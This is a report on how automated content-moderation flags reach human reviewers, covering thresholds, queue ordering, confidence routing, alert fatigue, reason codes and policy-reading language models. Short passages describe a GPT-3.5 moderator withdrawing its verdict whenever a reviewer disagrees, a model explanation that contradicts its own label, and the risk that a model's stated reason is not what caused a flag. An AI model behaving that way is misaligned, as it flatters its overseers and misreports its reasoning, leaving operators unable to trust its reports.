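# Explaining and documenting automated flags in content moderation: what human operators need in order to act

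## From automated flag to human decision

Content moderation means finding posts, images and messages that break a service's rules or the law, and removing them or making them harder to see. Large services use both software and people. The software checks new posts against databases of known illegal material, estimates how likely the others are to break a rule, and either acts on that estimate or passes the item to a person. Companies that run AI chatbots do something similar with users' conversations. In both settings, the people who review the hard cases see little beyond what the software shows them, and must decide from that whether to silence someone, leave them alone or call for help.

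A *flag* is a notice, from an automated system or a user, that an item may break a rule. In this report, the *operator* is the person who reviews the flag and can act on it, although the industry also uses the word for a company that deploys an AI model. *Escalation* means passing a case from software to a person, or from one person to another with more authority or expertise.

### One message through the process

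An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. Two players exchange thirty messages in the chat of an online game. Each message is one *turn*. In message 9 one player mentions which bus they take, and in message 17 the same player asks to be left alone. In message 24 the other player writes "see you at the bus stop tomorrow". A classifier, which is a program that has learned from examples people labelled earlier, gives message 24 a score of 0.71 for threats. The company has set its *threshold*, the score above which the system flags an item or acts on it, at 0.60. So the message gets a flag. (A score of 0.71 doesn't mean a 71% chance of a real threat, unless the company has checked the scores against outcomes and adjusted them to match.)

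Services handle flagged content differently, but Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes a simplified process that holds for most of the big ones. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, based it on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble.

If the classifier is confident enough, the service may take an item down within seconds without human review, as is common for spam. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that removes high-confidence posts at once and sends the remaining flags, user reports and appeals to trained reviewers. Suppose message 24's score of 0.71 is below the game company's threshold for automatic action, so a person has to review it.

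The threshold largely determines how much people have to read. If the company lowers it, *recall* (the share of rule-breaking messages that are flagged) goes up, but *precision* (the share of flagged items that break the rule) usually goes down. Where real threats are rare, precision can be poor even with a good classifier. EU law now requires the largest platforms to publish both numbers. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects them from eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, so by its own figures, its classifiers miss about half of all violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content, which would mean it caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. That is so low that YouTube was probably counting something else.

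Message 24 now joins a queue, and on many services it stays visible while it waits. Reviewing items in order of arrival would leave a harmful post that millions of people are watching behind older, milder ones. Ofcom notes that Meta ranks items by how likely they are to break a rule, how fast they are spreading and how severe the harm could be. This suits public posts, but a chat message to one person isn't spreading, so it will be reviewed early only if severity counts for enough. The recipient has probably read it already, so removing it does little for them, and restricting the sender's account might do more.

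When the operator opens the case, the screen should show a *reason code* (a short, standard label for the rule or signal that produced the flag) and an *evidence snippet* (the part of the flagged item that supports the reason). The operator can leave the message up, remove it, suspend the sender or escalate to a more senior colleague. Some actions are *quick controls* that take effect within seconds, such as hiding a message or muting an account.

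Whatever the operator decides, the company needs an *audit log*, a lasting record of what the system flagged, what the screen showed, who decided what, and why. A good log lets someone later *replay* the case, that is, reconstruct what the system did and what the operator saw. According to the European Commission, EU law requires services to send affected users a "statement of reasons" whenever they remove or restrict content.

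According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed to them. This isn't the error rate for moderation as a whole, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which in the first half of 2025 overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These reversals don't always mean that somebody looked at the post and disagreed with the platform. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, describes in its *Transparency Report* (2026) a large number of default decisions, in which it ruled for the user on procedural grounds because the platform didn't provide the content.

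### Who decides, and how long they have

Most of the published evidence concerns paid moderators, who work for the platform or a subcontractor and apply internal guidelines that the public often can't read. Calabrese and colleagues timed 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat on 2,400 posts each and found an average of 18.14 seconds a post. When shown only the post, the quickest moderator averaged 6.58 seconds and the slowest 45.03. These were single text posts in English, most of them hateful, and the moderators knew they were being timed. Reading thirty chat messages of ten words each would take an ordinary reader over a minute, about four times the Snapchat average, not counting the time needed to decide. An operator working at the usual pace will not read the whole game chat unless something on the screen gives them a reason to.

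A flagged item often waits in the queue for much longer than a reviewer spends looking at it. TikTok says it reviews 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to coverage of its hate speech figures for the second half of 2025 by Social Media Today, a trade news site. A day's wait is tolerable for many posts, but the sender of message 24 wrote "tomorrow", so a review that takes a day could come too late.

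On some services, the company gives volunteers from the community some responsibility for enforcing the rules. Volunteers are not always available, so a flag raised at three in the morning may have to wait. Moderators of a live chat or video stream, paid or not, are present during the conversation, but a message can do harm in the few seconds before anyone has finished reading it. Removing one item afterwards may not help much, so the company may have to stop the broadcast itself. TikTok interrupted 80,640 live rooms in Kenya between April and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya*.

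When staff review a flagged chatbot conversation, the company's own AI system has written some of the turns, and there is usually no audience to protect by taking something down. The reviewer has to judge whether the user means to hurt someone or is in danger, and whether to restrict the account or alert somebody outside the company. Ofcom's account covers services where users post for one another, and the EU figures come from social media, so neither gives a time for this work. The Snapchat average would be a poor guide, because a long conversation may contain one alarming turn among hundreds, and the meaning of that turn can depend on whether the user was writing a story.

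Outside recipients, such as the police, receive the case last. They can't open the company's review tool, so they have to rely on what the company sends them. They also have less time to act, because the classifier, the queue and at least one operator have already used some of it. If the game company decides at nine in the evening to refer message 24 to the police, the police have only that night to act.

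### How much of this work people still do

On the largest platforms, software now makes most removals without human involvement. TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, 97.4% of them through automated systems, the company's highest share so far. The remaining 2.6% came to about five million videos. TikTok's press service told 1news.az that the company's specialists handle the more complex and disputed cases, including content that users have reported (*TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*).

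The European numbers are similar. Social Media Today reports that TikTok made 94.1% of its roughly 104 million removals in the EU without human review in the first half of 2026. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024, though up by 64 on the previous half-year. The removals that did involve a person come to about six million, or around nine a day for each moderator. That is too few to fill a shift, so most of the work must lie elsewhere, presumably in appeals and in items that moderators looked at and left up. The share of removals that software makes is therefore a weaker guide than it seems to how much people still have to read.

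Meta is moving the same way. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years (Meta, 2026). It said that technology was better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, but that AI "doesn't replace human judgment", according to a statement quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. People will still make higher-level decisions, such as those on reports to law enforcement and account appeals, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. The change may be happening faster than the announcement suggests. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times story that large language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review, and should handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta's internal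 tests reportedly found that the models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations. Critics inside the company say that the models hide or block harmless posts and that Meta lacks adequate ways to measure their performance, which, if true, would make the test results hard to rely on. Meta rejects the criticism.

Comparing companies is harder still. Trujillo and colleagues analysed 630 million entries that the eight platforms sent to the EU's public database of moderation decisions for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated. X marked almost none, even though it claimed to have dealt with practically every item on the day it was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible without automation. Facebook and Instagram also marked none as fully automated, yet their own periodic reports describe extensive automated moderation.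 Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions partly automated in the database but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. In X's case, Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams produce the two sets of figures. A record that a person was involved could mean anything from a careful reading to one click on the software's suggestion.

### What the operator needs to know, and what can wait

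The operator reviewing message 24 wants to know why the system flagged it and what shows that it's a threat. The system flagged it because the threat classifier gave it 0.71, above the threshold of 0.60. The wording alone is weak evidence of a threat, because friends say "see you at the bus stop tomorrow" to each other every day. The grounds for worry lie almost entirely in the earlier messages. The recipient revealed which bus they take, then asked to be left alone, and seven messages later the sender announced a meeting at the stop.

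The questions of why a message was flagged, what shows it, and what led up to it can have different answers. Suppose the classifier reads one message at a time. Then messages 9 and 17 did not affect the 0.71, and an accurate explanation of the score would leave them out, although they are the best reason to act. If the screen explained only the score, the operator would see a number and a sentence that looks innocent on its own. But listing messages 9 and 17 under the heading "why this was flagged" would misrepresent how the software works. The operator needs to see both the explanation of the score and these other messages, and to be able to tell them apart.

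Whether the operator decided correctly is a separate question, mostly answered later in an appeal or audit. A well-explained flag can still be wrong, and an operator may follow it anyway (over-reliance) or dismiss a correct one (under-reliance). An operator can also make a sensible decision that turns out to be mistaken. For example, the two players may be cousins who always talk this way, but the operator can't tell that from the thirty messages. Muting the sender for an hour could then be reasonable on the evidence, and an appeal could still rightly reverse it.

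It also isn't always obvious what to check a decision against. In the study by Calabrese and colleagues, individual Snapchat moderators agreed with crowdworkers' labels between 73% and 92% of the time on posts without explanations. But the researchers point out that platforms treat professional moderators' decisions as the correct ones. We therefore can't tell from the percentages who was wrong when the two groups disagreed.

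## Deciding which flags a person should see

A large service can't have people read every message that might be harmful, so it has to choose which ones they see. The choice is hard because serious harms are rare, and when a harm is rare, most flags for it are false even if the classifier is good.

### Why most flags for a rare harm are false

Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its *false-alarm rate*). That produces 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones a day. At 18 seconds a flag, roughly what Snapchat's moderators took over a single post, reviewing them all would take nearly seven people an eight-hour shift without breaks. The company could raise the threshold instead, which might give the figures in the right-hand column.

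| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| True flags a day | 900 | 700 |
| False flags a day | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 41% |
| Review time a day | about 54 hours | about 8.5 hours |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 300 |

The stricter setting needs about a sixth of the work and misses three times as many harmful messages. The looser setting finds 200 more harmful messages but takes 46 more hours of review, or about 14 minutes per extra message found. That time is well spent if the message is a threat to someone's life but hard to justify if it's a swear word, so a company should probably set a different threshold for each type of harm.

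The same arithmetic works for any classifier. The odds that a flag is true equal the odds that a message is harmful, multiplied by the recall and divided by the false-alarm rate. Here that is 1 to 999, times 90, or about 1 to 11. If 1 message in 10 were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 91%. A vendor who tests on a sample full of harmful messages can therefore truthfully report a higher precision than the buyer will get. A company can also raise precision without improving the classifier by running it where harm is more common. For example, it could run the classifier only on messages that users have already reported, but it would then miss harms that nobody reports.

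The number in the bottom row is the hardest to get because, under the looser setting, the 100 missed messages are scattered among 989,110 that the system didn't flag. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would spend about 50 hours and find one missed message on average.

### Putting the queue in order

Suppose the company uses the looser setting but has 40 hours of reviewer time a day, enough to review 8,000 of the 10,890 flags. The other 2,890 wait, and the next day's flags join them. Reviewers never reach the flags at the bottom of the queue, so the order of the queue also decides which flags a person sees.

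The simplest way to order flags is by the classifier's score. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, describes a Google tool that gives images and videos higher priority for review the more likely they are to be abusive. This is reasonable when everything in the queue is flagged for the same very serious harm, but in a mixed queue it would put near-certain spam ahead of a possible suicide note.

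Ordering flags by severity doesn't account for how likely a flag is to be true or whether anyone can still help. If a classifier for a terrible harm has a precision of 2%, reviewers will read 49 false flags for each true one before they get to anything else. Everyday harassment might never reach the front of the queue, although it is far more common.

Reach, the number of people who will see an item, is a useful guide to which flagged public posts a person should review, but a bad guide for blackmail, grooming and threats, which often happen in private.

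Ordering flags by urgency would work better for message 24, the one about the bus stop. But the classifier's 0.71 is a score for threats and doesn't reflect the word "tomorrow", so the company would need separate software to pick out times and places. Most people who mean harm also don't say when they will act. Serious cases with no stated time can wait indefinitely behind newer, more urgent ones unless flags move up the queue as they age.

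A company can also put the most uncertain items first, those with scores close to the threshold. The argument is that a person adds most where the software could have gone either way, and that these decisions make good training examples for the next version. But this ordering doesn't account for harm, so a borderline insult comes before an obvious death threat. It also doesn't help catch cases where the software is confident and wrong.

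These factors can be combined to estimate how much harm a minute of review would prevent: the chance that the flag is true, times the severity, times the share of the harm that is still preventable, divided by the minutes needed. Suppose message 24 has a 5% chance of being a real threat, a severity of 1,000 points, and an 80% chance that acting tonight would help. That comes to 40 points, or 20 points a minute if it takes two minutes to read. Suppose also that an insult on a live stream is 90% likely to break the rules, with 20,000 viewers still to see it and a severity of one point per thousand viewers. That comes to 18 points, but review takes only 18 seconds, so the insult scores 60 points a minute and should be reviewed first. If the severity of a real threat were 5,000 points, message 24 would score 100 points a minute and be reviewed before the insult.

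Whether the right number is 1,000 or 5,000 is a judgement about what matters, which no experiment can settle. The company makes that judgement even if nobody writes it down. The formula also needs real probabilities, so the company can't use the raw 0.71.

### Routing by the system's confidence

A moderation system can decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to people. This works better than the system alone only if its confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong and people get enough of those cases right. If its confidence is just as high when it is wrong, its mistakes go unreviewed, while reviewers spend time on cases it would have handled correctly.

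Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions cover expert knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and spotting deception, but not content moderation. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers took its most common answer and the average confidence behind it. They also collected three to five answers per question, with confidence ratings, from more than 420 members of the public. They dropped one set of 300 questions on which the model was almost always right. They used 40% of the rest to convert stated confidence into an estimated chance of being correct and to choose the thresholds, and tested on the remaining 952.

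The simplest routing rule used the model's answer when its confidence was above a threshold and the people's majority answer otherwise. Other rules also took the people's confidence into account. The people's majority answer alone was right 49.9% of the time, the model alone 68.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain over the model alone is about four questions out of 952. The researchers estimated that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain may well be noise.

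People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so there wasn't much to gain from sending questions to them. A perfect router would have captured all of that gain, but the best real one captured less than a twentieth of it. The model's confidence was distributed similarly for its right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them well. Between 93% and 99% of questions stayed with the model.

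The results on deception are the most relevant to moderation, where ordinary-looking messages often hide harmful intentions. On the three sets of deception questions, the model's confidence didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If you picked one of each at random, the chance that the model had been more confident in the right one was about 50%. On a set called Hidden Agenda, people did slightly better than the model, though only by one question in 60, and they tended to detect social manipulation while the model detected technical threats. This suggests routing cases by type. For example, a company might send every possible grooming case to a person, whatever the score. Xu and colleagues propose looking for better signals than stated confidence, such as measurements of a model's internal activity that detect when it is confidently wrong, but they tested neither these signals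 nor routing by type.

They did test whether help from the AI makes people better at the cases that reach them. They showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the 191 questions on which it was least confident. On the 122 questions they kept for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had got right, where people gained 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

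Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. The term seems slightly too strong, because people didn't get worse on the questions where the model was wrong. But they did fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. An operator who sees "threat" listed above "joke between friends" may make the same mistake.

In another version, the model broke each question into about nine smaller ones, sent people only those on which its confidence was below 0.8, and then combined the answers into a final one. Accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose by 25 points for reading long texts and by 10 for fact-checking, but fell by 41.7 for graduate-level science. It didn't change for deception. The model had divided those conversations by subject matter, so people got questions about, say, gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving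 suspiciously. A review tool that splits a conversation into separate messages and asks about each could fail in the same way. On the full test set, neither kind of help beat the 69.3% from plain routing.

Professional moderators know their rules far better than the public knows graduate-level science, so they might add more than these participants did. A different model might also give more informative confidence scores. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments did find gains from combining people with AI. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that low-confidence cases are the ones that need people. A company can check this on its own data by having people also review a random sample of high-confidence cases.

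### What OpenAI's image classifier changes for reviewers

Setting a sensible threshold requires knowing the classifier's precision and recall, but these figures have been scarce for child safety tools. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) write that organisations routinely give up on such tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them. A model card is a short document that sets out what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails.

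In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) described a new classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Older tools compare uploads with digital fingerprints of images already identified as illegal. The new classifier estimates whether an image that nobody has identified before is abusive. Reviewers can use its risk scores to decide what to look at first, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

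OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, to train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. The answers in such a test set are known, so it can show how many abusive images the classifier misses. OpenAI also ran an online evaluation on images that users had uploaded, and early partners tried the classifier on their own services.

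Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, still including about 100 abusive images. Precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. OpenAI also says that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this restates the same result, since halving the flags while keeping the true ones must roughly double the precision.

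The percentage doesn't show how high the precision is, since a 48% cut fits a rise from 10% to 19% as well as a rise from 40% to 77%. It also doesn't account for images that both tools miss. The cut would save reviewers time and let strangers see fewer innocent people's pictures, but reviewers would still see about as much abuse as before, because nearly all the images removed from the queue are harmless.

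To measure precision on live uploads, someone has to check the flagged images and decide which ones count as abuse. The partners' three results measure different things, so they can't be compared as scores on the same test. At fal, which hosts image-generation models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. That is precision for the top scores only, and it could be much lower for lower-scoring flags. The video service invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which is an enforcement rate. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one type of material.

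Abusive images that the classifier fails to flag never enter the review queue, and these misses can be uneven across racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier misses about 39 in every 100 abusive images of Black children and between 10 and 16 in every 100 of the others. Reordering the queue can't help, because these images aren't in it. A lower threshold would catch some of them but also produce more false flags. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause, but they also credit it for publishing the gap. They note that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their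 developers don't publish model cards.

By fal's figure, more than a quarter of flags could be wrong even at the top scores, and an accusation of this kind can ruin someone's life. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), organisations that want free access must have a way to review and report flagged images. ROOST makes Coop, a free review tool that works with the classifier.

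### What repeated false alarms do to attention

In the calculations so far, we have assumed that a reviewer recognises every true flag. This becomes less plausible as the number of false flags grows, because people tend to respond more slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that has usually been false. This tendency is called the *cry-wolf effect*. People who work with computer alerts call the resulting state *alarm fatigue* or *alert fatigue*.

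Some of this behaviour is sensible. In the looser queue above, an operator who dismissed every flag unread would be right 91.7% of the time. If the company judges operators by speed and accuracy, it encourages them to do this.

Most of the evidence here comes from security operations centres (SOCs), where analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of a break-in. As in moderation, software raises the alarm and a person has to decide whether it's real. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, who confirmed that their tools produced many false alarms and that people had to check them by hand. The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners about the limits of those tools and the quality of the alarms. Interviews can show what analysts struggle with, but not how many real attacks they overlook because of the false alarms, since analysts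 don't know what they overlooked.

The usual cautionary example is the American retailer Target, whose security team overlooked alerts from its security tools in 2013 about malware that was stealing customers' card data. A column in SC Media, a trade publication, attributes this to the large number of false positives the team was dealing with. That may be right, but it's one case explained in hindsight, and the column doesn't report how often the same team caught real attacks under the same conditions.

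There is some disagreement about how much false alarms matter. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed people in these centres and found that managers and analysts disagreed about important problems. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports that Kokulu and colleagues also argued that false positives had no significant effect on how the centres operated. The answer may depend partly on whether one asks managers or analysts.

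The 2026 study is more direct than interviews about the work. It shows analysts various alarms and records both what they decide and how they explain it. The researchers argue that analysts who can't explain their decisions well need better decision-support systems. The explanations are useful because you can't tell from a verdict alone whether an analyst examined the evidence or just learned that a certain alarm is usually false. An analyst who relied on that pattern would do well until a real attack set off one of the familiar alarms.

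None of this measures how much attention moderators lose, but we can work out how much loss would cancel the benefit of the looser setting. The looser setting puts 900 harmful messages a day in front of reviewers, and the stricter one 700. If reading eleven false flags for every true one leads reviewers to dismiss 22% of the true ones, they will catch about 700, the same number as reviewers on the stricter setting who miss nothing. The company would then pay for 46 extra hours of review a day without finding any more harmful messages.

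## Writing a reason code that can be acted on

Operators who see eleven false flags for every true one need to see quickly what violation each flag is for and what raised it. Suppose the screen for message 24, the one about the bus stop, shows only "Unsafe content (0.71)". The operator can't tell which rule to apply, whether a program or the recipient flagged the message, or whether 0.71 is a high score. The message looks innocent, so a busy operator would probably dismiss the flag.

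### What each part of the reason is for

A useful reason names both the rule and the clause within it, because what the operator has to check depends on the clause. For example, a rule on "Threats" covers both an open promise to hurt someone and a hint that only the recipient would understand. The operator mostly has to rule out a joke or a quotation for an open promise, but needs to know what happened between the two people earlier to judge a hint. If the company acts, it can also use the clause's wording in its notice to the user.

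The reason should also give the trigger, because what the operator needs to check depends on it. When an image matches known illegal material, somebody has normally judged that material already, so the operator mainly has to confirm the match. A keyword rule fires on a word regardless of its meaning, so the operator has to check what the word means in context. A classifier may have reacted to almost anything in the text. A user report comes from someone who may know the background or have a grudge. If the recipient of message 24 had reported it, that alone would be a reason to take it more seriously.

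A score means little without its threshold, and even a score of 0.71 shown with a threshold of 0.60 doesn't tell an operator how often similar flags are right. If the company has checked past flags, it can add a line such as "about 1 in 20 flags in this range were real threats". Severity needs its own field, because otherwise an operator may read 0.71 as "fairly serious".

A suggested action saves time only if it fits the case. For message 24, "Read from message 9, then consider muting the sender" would help more than "Remove message".

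Finally, the reason should carry the versions of the model and the policy. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a dataset of 50,000 social media posts in which a change of policy alters the correct label of 10,000. The researchers built the dataset to study such changes, so one in five isn't a typical rate. But an operator who wants to follow last month's decision on a similar message has to know whether the rule has changed since. (A later section covers how to store the versions.)

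### Reasons for refused loans and removed posts

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer than platforms have. In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give refused applicants a right to them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the reasons must be specific, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. "Unsafe content (0.71)" would not meet that standard. The official commentary on the regulation adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also says the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a lender can't just pick the standard phrase that sounds most reasonable.

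The same commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant. That would be too little detail for an operator, because the lender has already made a decision, while the operator still has to make one and needs to know what to look at.

Platforms have a similar duty under the EU's Digital Services Act, and all but the smallest must also copy each statement of reasons to the public database that Trujillo and colleagues analysed. Each entry records the restriction, whether the content was illegal or only broke the platform's own terms, and which law or term applied. It also records whether the platform acted on a notice or on its own initiative, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. The explanation goes in free-text fields.

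The platform must also choose a category from a fixed list, which includes scams and fraud, self-harm, violence, protection of minors, intellectual property, and illegal or harmful speech. The platform can add narrower keywords. The Commission revised the list in July 2025, adding cyber violence and a catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms. Message 24 could plausibly go under violence or cyber violence, so two platforms might count the same message differently.

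These entries suit a regulator comparing platforms, but they have no fields for score, threshold, severity or model version. An operator's reason code therefore has to contain more than the public record. X marked almost none of its decisions as automated, which suggests that fixed fields don't guarantee accurate entries.

### Fixed codes and free text

A company can count fixed codes, use them to send cases to the right team, and translate each one once. With 60 codes and the EU's 24 official languages, that is 1,440 short texts at most. If each flag had a newly written sentence instead, every sentence would need translating, and someone would have to read thousands of them to learn which rule produced the most false alarms.

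Some systems combine fixed values with free text. Xbox's developer documentation describes how game companies can moderate items that players publish through Microsoft's PlayFab service. An item's status must be awaiting moderation, approved or rejected, and the moderator can add a reason in free text. The company can count its rejections immediately, but it can't count the reasons for them, and some rejections may have no recorded reason.

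Free text can record details that no list of codes anticipates. The code "implied threat," for example, leaves out that the sender named a place the recipient had mentioned fifteen messages earlier. Language models can now write explanations with this kind of detail for every flag, but the explanations can contradict themselves. *SMARTER* (2025) includes one in which a model describes a post as an attack on gay people that meets the definition of hate speech, then concludes that the post is "labeled as 'Normal.'"

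A model can also abandon its stated reason when an operator disagrees. In *LLM-Mod* (2024), researchers used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to moderate Reddit posts. It flagged a pun about working "8 hours gay" instead of straight, and fluently justified the flag by citing a rule against targeting a sexual orientation. When the researchers, playing the human moderator, replied that the joke didn't discriminate, the model withdrew its verdict. The researchers may well have been right about the joke, but a model that changes its verdict whenever an operator disagrees can't catch the operator's mistakes.

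I expect a template to work better than a bare code or an unrestricted sentence. Each fixed code selects a sentence with blanks, which software fills from the conversation: "Sender names a place (message 24) that the recipient mentioned (message 9)." The software can still fill a blank wrongly, but the operator can quickly check the numbered messages. Specific wording matters, since Snapchat's moderators often ignored generic reasons in an experiment I describe in the next section.

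### How fine the categories should be

It makes sense to split a category on the operator's screen when its parts call for different checks or different actions. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a sample policy on dangerous challenges for teenagers that separates glorifying a challenge (DC1.a), encouraging someone to try it (DC1.b), social pressure (DC1.c) and competitive framing (DC1.d). All four lead to the same verdict, so an operator who only has to apply the policy could work with the single label "promotes a dangerous challenge". The policy team may still want the separate codes to see which clause causes the most mistakes. The system can store the fine code and show the operator the coarse one. Storing the fine code also makes the EU entries easier, because software can merge fine categories into coarse ones but can't split coarse ones afterwards.

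New categories also change the statistics. In May 2026, Sightengine, which sells image-checking software, gave images from the Grok generator their own class. According to its *API Changelog*, these images had previously been labelled "other". A customer tracking "other" month by month could have seen a drop unrelated to what users were posting.

Message 24 could reasonably carry two codes, one for an implied threat and one for contacting someone who has asked to be left alone. The model in *LPG* (2026) allows for this, because it receives a numbered list of rules and must name every rule that an unsafe item breaks. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested one model by asking about ten kinds of harm separately and keeping only the label with the highest score. Keeping one label makes accuracy easier to measure, but on a review screen it could hide the code that matters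 most. If a message scored 0.90 for rude language and 0.71 for threats, the operator would see only the code for rude language.

OpenAI's guide recommends that a policy state which violation takes precedence when several apply. For review, the code with the most serious consequences if true should usually come first, with the others listed below it. If two codes are based on the same few words, the screen should show this, because reviewers may otherwise mistake them for separate pieces of evidence.

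There should also be a code for "no clear reason". A classifier can give a high score to a message that fits no clause, and without such a code somebody has to pick the nearest clause, which can mislead the operator, as a later section explains. "Score above threshold, no rule identified" would be a poor reason to give a refused borrower, but it's an honest one to give an operator, who can still look for a rule. If they don't find one, they shouldn't act against the user. The company should track how often the code is used, because a sudden rise could mean a new kind of abuse or a faulty classifier.

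### What review tools record today

When a reviewer decides a case in Coop, ROOST's review tool, Coop sends the platform a short record. In ROOST's example, the record identifies the post, the action (delete), the policy (spam) and the rule that fired (machine-learning spam detection). These fields are enough to count and route cases, but the example has no score, threshold or version, so a company would need to store those elsewhere.

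In Osprey, the author of a rule can write the reason in advance. One example rule in ROOST's documentation bans any user whose post contains a certain word and attaches the comment 'User said "hello"'. Because a person wrote the comment for that rule, it is as dependable as a fixed code. It is less dependable if the company links several rules to one ban, which ROOST's instructions allow, because the same comment would appear whichever rule fired. The record should therefore name the rule as well.

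In August 2026, the vendor Moderation API added an "Outcome" panel to its review screen. According to the company's *Recommendation Reasons in Item Detail*, the panel shows the recommended action (reject, review or allow), a severity score and the rule responsible. That rule can be one of the customer's own, the built-in severity thresholds, or the default setting when nothing matched. Operators can hover over a label to see its score against the threshold and whether it was a "shadow" flag, which the system records but doesn't count towards the decision. The customer's software receives the cause as machine-readable reason codes.

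This covers most of the fields above, but the vendor's list doesn't include model or policy versions, and the vendor gives no evidence that the panel improves decisions. Moderation API also takes the author's trust level into account, so a comment that would pass from a user of three years might go to review if it came from a new account. If the author's record changed the outcome, the reason should include that, or the operator will search the comment for a problem that isn't there.

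### Models that read the policy

When a policy clause appears beside a classifier's score, someone at the company has usually decided to pair them, for example by having a high threat score appear as "Threats 3.2". The clause doesn't come from the classifier itself because a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it.

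gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, works differently. The company gives it a written policy and a message, and it reasons about how the one applies to the other before giving a verdict. Changing the policy doesn't require retraining. The model can return a bare 0 or 1, add the identifier of the rule, or add a confidence level and a short rationale as well. OpenAI suggests policies of about 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), without vague terms such as "generally", and with a route to human review for ambiguous cases.

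*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model with two modes. The fast mode returns only a label and, on request, a list of categories. The slower mode applies the customer's policy and writes out its reasoning for an operator or auditor. OpenAI has published ready-made policies on risks to teenagers for use with its model, announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

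The rule given in such a model's output can still be wrong. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model was tested on several policies at once and got every one right on 46.3% of items. A single error counts as a failure, so its accuracy on each policy may be much higher. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would score about the same. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't calculate the actual accuracy per policy. It also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the model is too slow and costly to run on all content. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that its internal version evaluates.

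### Whether the stated reason is the real one

If a language model wrote the reason given for a flag, that reason may not be what caused the flag. An operator who reads "flagged because the sender names a time and place" will assume that it is.

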